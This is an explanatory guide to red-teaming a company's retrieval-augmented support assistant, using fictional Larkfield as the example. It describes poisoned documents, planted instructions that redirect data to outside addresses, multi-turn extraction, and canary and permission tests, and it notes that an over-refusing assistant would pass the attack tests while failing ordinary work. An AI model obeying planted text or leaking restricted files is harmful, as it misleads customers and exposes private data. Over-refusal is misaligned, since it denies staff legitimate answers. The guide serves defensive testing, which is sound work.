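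## How can a RAG system be tested for poisoning and over-disclosure?

An administrator can turn off risky features, but the settings don't show whether an assistant still repeats planted text or leaks private files. The operator has to test for both with its own documents and accounts. One example is Larkfield, a fictional company that makes home heaters. Its support assistant answers employees' questions from manuals, policies, internal notes and resolved customer tickets, and drafts their replies to customers.

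According to *RAG-TESTER* (2026), a test case for a RAG system needs at least a collection of documents, a question and an expected result. The expected result can be a particular answer, or a refusal if the documents don't contain the answer. Larkfield's security tests also have to specify the account used to ask the question.

### Start with the threats

Larkfield's testers first list who could cause harm, how, and what would count as a failure.

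| Threat | Way in | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| A customer plants false repair advice | A ticket that enters the index once staff resolve it | The assistant gives the advice as fact |
| An employee changes the refund rule | An edit to the company wiki | The assistant gives the wrong refund period |
| A support agent looks for confidential files | Questions to the assistant | The agent learns something from a file they can't open |
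| An outsider wants customer data | An email with hidden instructions | The assistant sends data to an outside address |
| Nobody is attacking | An ordinary request | A draft to a customer reveals a private fact about an employee |

Testers also decide in advance how many failures and lost answers they will accept, because after the tests they would be tempted to accept whatever they found.

The tests run on a copy of the system with the same models, settings and permission rules, because false repair advice in the live system could reach a customer with a gas heater. The copy sends outgoing requests to a server that Larkfield controls, so the testers can see an attempted leak without losing any data.

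### Plant false documents and compare with a clean run

Suppose the true refund period is 30 days. The testers write a page that says 14 days and record its test number in a separate list, because a detector or the model could recognize the test from a visible marker in the text. They do the same for many other facts, then ask a clean copy and a poisoned copy of the system the same questions, repeating each several times because a model's answers can vary between runs.

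As in the WARP tests on deep-research agents, the testers record retrieval, citation and the claim itself separately. Results for 200 questions might look like this:

| Result | Clean copy | Poisoned copy |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever returned the planted page | 0 | 120 |
| The answer cited the page | 0 | 84 |
| The answer stated the false claim as fact | 4 | 64 |

The clean copy gave the false answer 2% of the time, so the planted pages account for about 30 of the 32 percentage points. If 62 of the false answers came after the retriever returned the planted page, the model repeated the page's claim 52% of the times it read the page. A new filter might lower the figure in the first row but leave that 52% unchanged, and an attacker who got past the filter would then succeed as often as before.

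The testers then vary four features of the pages. They include or omit the question's exact words, make the pages short or normal length, and use one, three or five reworded copies. They also state the claim plainly, present it as a correction, or replace it with an instruction. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations for each fact. Changing one feature at a time requires only seven, but it could miss an effect that appears only when two features change together.

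This variation matters because, as Kumar and Sahaym showed, a detector may recognise how researchers built their test poison. Larkfield should therefore report the share of planted pages that contain the exact question, how closely those pages match real documents in length, and the false-positive rate at the threshold it actually uses.

Tests for planted instructions should last for several messages, because a test that ends after one answer would miss instructions that take effect later. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes instructions that take effect only after a later event, such as the user's next request.

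One tester should know how the defences work and see which pages get through. In *AgentRedBench*, a benchmark of planted instructions (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), retries raised the attack success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and adapting the text to feedback added another 8.3. The second figure comes from 96 paired cases and has a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +21, so it doesn't establish that adapting helped.

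*Protection Is Not One Event*, which surveys 118 studies of RAG defences, found only 11 that let the attacker ask several questions and adapt them to the replies. Another 51 allowed the attacker only one question. Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their defence improved protection.

### Plant canaries and ask from different accounts

To test disclosure, testers put canaries in restricted files. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) ends each canary with six random letters or digits, which gives about 2.2 billion possible endings, so testers can trace a leaked canary to its test. Each canary sits where a real password or key would be, and the software searches nine output channels for it.

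Those canaries also contain the word "canary", which a capable model could recognise as a sign of a test. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026) used strings that resemble real access keys and database addresses, and also counted partial matches as leaks. Larkfield could use strings that look like its own contract numbers.

A random string reveals copying but not paraphrase, so each restricted file also needs an invented fact. *ContextLeak* (2025) used both kinds of canary, and its false facts included the claim that the sun rises in the west. A plausible fact would suit Larkfield better, because a model might correct or ignore an absurd one. For example, a draft recall plan could say the recall will begin in a town where Larkfield has no customers.

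The testers log in as three employees and ask the same questions from each account:

| File | Support agent | Team leader | Safety engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | May see | May see | May see |
| Complaint about a support agent | May not see | May see | May not see |
| Draft recall plan | May not see | May not see | May see |

The safety engineer has to receive the fact from the recall plan. If nobody receives it, the retriever may have failed to find the file, and the other two accounts' clean results are weak evidence of protection. *Protection Is Not One Event* describes a similar problem in a study of clinical notes, where the attack recovered almost nothing even from the unprotected system.

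Testers need to log in to check whether Larkfield's software looks up the right permissions. *TRAP* (2026) also compares authorised and unauthorised users who request the same types of document, but it states the user's role in the question, so it tests only whether the model respects a role it has been told about.

Testers search each answer, its citations and the file titles it displays, as well as the text the model received. In one experiment cited in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a system that retrieved documents before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text on 86.1% of questions. Testers who checked only the answers could miss this fault until the permission check failed.

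*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) checked the model's input directly. Its two permission-aware designs assembled 200,000 contexts, none of which contained a forbidden item. When the system ignored permissions, 82% of 100,000 contexts did. The permission-aware designs also found at least as much of the permitted evidence. On an earlier version of the software, the tests caught 71 deliberately introduced faults. Larkfield can try a simple version of this by switching off the permission filter in its copy and checking that the canaries turn up. If they don't, the test is faulty.

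Logs and caches need their own checks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that customers can receive each other's data if a cache doesn't store answers separately for each customer or session. To test for this, the safety engineer asks about the recall plan, and the support agent immediately asks the identical question. The testers also search the logs for canaries and check which accounts can open the logs.

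A user may spread an extraction attempt over many questions, as in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, so testers should also use the support agent's account to ask a series of questions that build on earlier answers. They should test in every language that staff speak. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a filter that blocked extraction requests in English but allowed leaks on 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili ones.

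### Withdraw a permission and ask again

The testers next remove the team leader's access to the complaint and repeat the questions immediately, an hour later and after the next indexing run to record how long the old access lasts. They then delete the file and search the index for its chunks, because some vector databases mark a deleted embedding as removed without erasing it. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a study in which an attacker could reconstruct text from such embeddings until the operator rebuilt the index.

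*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a related failure, in which an agent keeps using a withdrawn record. In two runs on the same data, mem0, a memory store for AI agents, returned none of the 81 expired records with its default filter on. With the filter off, it returned all 81 and ranked them first, and agents chose an unsafe action in 42.1% of 810 trials. A defence in the prompt lowered this only to 36.0%. Because changing one setting could undo the protection, the test is worth repeating after every software update.

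### Check what the assistant passes on

Some tests need a user who is allowed to see a fact and a recipient who is not. Suppose a support agent asks the assistant to tell a customer why a repair is late. According to the file, the technician is recovering from surgery and a colleague will come on Thursday. The customer needs the new date but not the medical reason.

The testers score both leaked and missing facts, as Fu and colleagues did in CI-Work. They then address the same request to the technician's manager, who needs to know about the sick leave. An assistant that always leaves out medical facts would pass the first task but fail the second.

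### Score paraphrased leaks

A search for copied text can miss most of a leak. *Protection Is Not One Event* includes an experiment on 192 documents, each with three facts for an attacker to find. A filter that removed matching eight-word strings eliminated the copying of long passages. But an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the earlier replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B.

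Larkfield's testers should therefore list the private facts in each file before the test and score every answer against that list. If the file says that a technician had surgery on 3 May, the answer "he had an operation last month" reveals the surgery but not the exact date. If testers score these as two facts, they don't have to decide whether the whole sentence leaked.

A language model can do most of this scoring. It is given one fact and one answer, and decides whether the answer reveals the fact. It shouldn't be told which defence was running, and people should score a sample of the same cases without seeing its decisions. *SynChain* (2026) used this kind of check on 100 randomly chosen runs of an attack on AI agents, and the model and the human reviewers agreed on 96. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.911. All four disagreements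 were false alarms by the model.

An overall agreement rate can hide how often a judge model misses violations. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge model agreed with experts on 86.7% of 270 answers. The paper says the judge missed one violation in ten, but that figure divides the 26 missed violations by all 270 answers. The paper's other numbers imply about 195 real violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

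Judges can do much worse on answers produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or about 22%. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Four other judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The study concerns harmful content rather than private facts, but its results are a good reason to validate a judge on answers from the attacks that Larkfield runs.

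Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for a judge's known errors. Applied to leaks, it is:

estimated leak rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real leaks the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers it does not flag. Suppose these are 90% and 95%, and the judge flags 8% of all answers. The estimated leak rate is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%, less than half of the 8% the judge flagged.

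The correction is only as reliable as the human labels it uses. If the true specificity were 92% instead of 95%, the same 8% would be consistent with no leaks. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a fairly inaccurate judge, it took about 200 human-labelled answers to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

Since leaks should be rare, Larkfield could have people read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. When it compares two versions of the assistant, it should measure the judge's accuracy on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest difference in the judge's errors between versions can reverse a close result.

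### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose the support agent's account asks 100 independent questions and receives nothing private. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
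|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dingeto and Leeney applied the same rule to a filter that raised no false alarms on 110 harmless texts, and reported an upper limit of 2.7% on its false-alarm rate. Many other researchers leave such limits out. *Protection Is Not One Event* raised serious concerns about 72 of the 118 studies it reviewed because they gave single estimates without any measure of uncertainty.

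The rule requires independent trials. If Larkfield asks 20 questions 15 times each, it has 300 answers but much less information than 300 different questions would give. A standard adjustment is:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of repeats of each question and r is the correlation between their results. With r = 0.5, the 300 answers count as 37.5 independent trials, and the highest plausible leak rate rises from 1% to about 8%. Spreading 300 independent trials over ten types of attack leaves 30 for each type, so the highest plausible leak rate for any one type is about 10%.

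Even these limits understate the risk from a determined attacker. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers also look for the wording, file or language that the testers left out, and they learn from each reply. The 3/n limit covers only future questions that resemble the tested ones, so Larkfield should report its best-informed tester's results separately instead of averaging them with the others.

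### Count the useful answers lost

An assistant that refuses every question would pass all the attack tests. AgentRedBench avoids this problem by also scoring whether the attack failed and the agent completed the user's real task in the same run. If Larkfield's defences stop 190 of 200 attacks but the assistant completes the task in only 150 of those 190 runs, it scores 95% for stopping attacks and 75% for stopping the attack and completing the task.

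Testers should also run ordinary questions with the defences on and off. Suppose the assistant answers 180 of 200 correctly with them off and 168 with them on. The net loss is 12, but the defences may have turned 16 correct answers wrong and corrected four others. Reading those 16 can reveal a pattern. For instance, if most of them depended on a newly updated manual, a filter may be blocking genuine corrections as poison.

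### What guidance and public tools cover

*LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) is from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. It covers unauthorised access, leaks between customers who share a database, reconstruction of text from embeddings, poisoning, and unwanted changes in the model's behaviour. It recommends permission-aware databases, checks on sources, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter, but gives no test method, number of trials or acceptable result for these controls. OWASP's 2026 list ranks vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

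ATLAS is more useful for choosing attacks to test. Its entry on RAG poisoning, AML.T0070, covers both false information and planted instructions. Related entries describe how an attacker learns which sources a system indexes, writes text that the system will retrieve, gets that text in through a public form or help desk, and manipulates citations. Another covers sending private data out through an image address, as in EchoLeak. ATLAS describes techniques but gives no success rates for comparing systems. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, but the *RAG Poisoning* page there doesn't yet connect the attack to any defence.

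AgentRedBench scores agents on 215 scenarios across 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one scenario, a planted customer note changes where the agent sends an account summary. One model writes a new attack for each run, and another judges whether it worked. Without a filter, attacks fully or partly succeeded on 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models, and on 81% against Gemini 3 Flash.

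Those rates are too high to represent ordinary attacks because Dingeto and Leeney kept only the scenarios, out of 1,731 candidates, that had at least partly worked against Claude Haiku 4.5. All eight models have newer successors. A second model agreed with the judge on 92.1% of 178 attempts, but two models can both miss something that people would notice.

| Resource | What Larkfield can use it for | What Larkfield must add |
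|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 2025 entry | A checklist of risks and controls | Test steps, sample sizes and pass marks |
| MITRE ATLAS | A list of attack techniques to try | Test documents and measurements |
| AgentRedBench | Tests of planted instructions in connected services | False facts, different users' rights and its own files |

Dingeto and Leeney keep the standard scenarios private and return only overall success rates, so that developers can't train models on the answers. Larkfield should hold back some of its own tests for the same reason. If its engineers adjust the filters until every known test passes, only unfamiliar tests can show whether the system has improved.

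### Repeat the tests and monitor the live system

*RAG-TESTER* notes that the same question can produce a different result after a change of language model, embedding model, retrieval settings or documents. Larkfield doesn't have to repeat everything each time:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Language model | Planted documents, extraction, messages to other people, and the judge's accuracy |
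| Retriever or embedding model | Planted documents, canaries from every account, and ordinary questions |
| New source of documents | Planted documents from that source, and canaries in its restricted files |
| Permissions, cache or memory | Canaries from every account, and withdrawn access |
| No known change | A small fixed set every week, because a supplier may update a hosted model |

Monitoring catches problems that the tests missed. For each answer, Larkfield should log the account, its permissions at that moment, the identifiers and versions of the retrieved chunks, the model version, the answer and any outgoing request. Storing chunk identifiers instead of their full text keeps the log from becoming another store of private documents, but investigators then need access to the old versions of the chunks.

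A new page that starts appearing in answers to unrelated questions may be poisoned. An account that retrieves an unusually large number of different documents may be extracting them, even if each question looks normal. Larkfield can also keep a few decoy files in the live system that nobody needs for their job, and send an alert if a canary from one of them appears in an answer. The decoys shouldn't contain false policies, which could mislead staff. Xie and colleagues' CanaryRAG goes further and marks every retrieved chunk.

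When an employee reports a wrong or indiscreet answer, the log lets Larkfield trace it:

1. Find the answer's entry and restore the same chunks in the test copy.
2. Repeat the question without each chunk in turn, then without groups of similar chunks, because several planted pages may support each other.
3. Use the provenance record to find out who added or changed the responsible document. For a leak, compare the account's permissions in the log with the file's permissions at the time.
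4. Search the log for everyone else whose answers used the document, and correct what they were told.
5. Remove the document along with its embeddings, summaries and cached answers, then ask the question again.
6. Add the case to the regular tests.

The second step should use chunk identifiers rather than the titles in the answer. ATLAS describes an attack in which one record contains text made to look like a separate document, with its own title, author and date. The model may cite this fake document, but an investigator who searches for its title won't find a file to delete.
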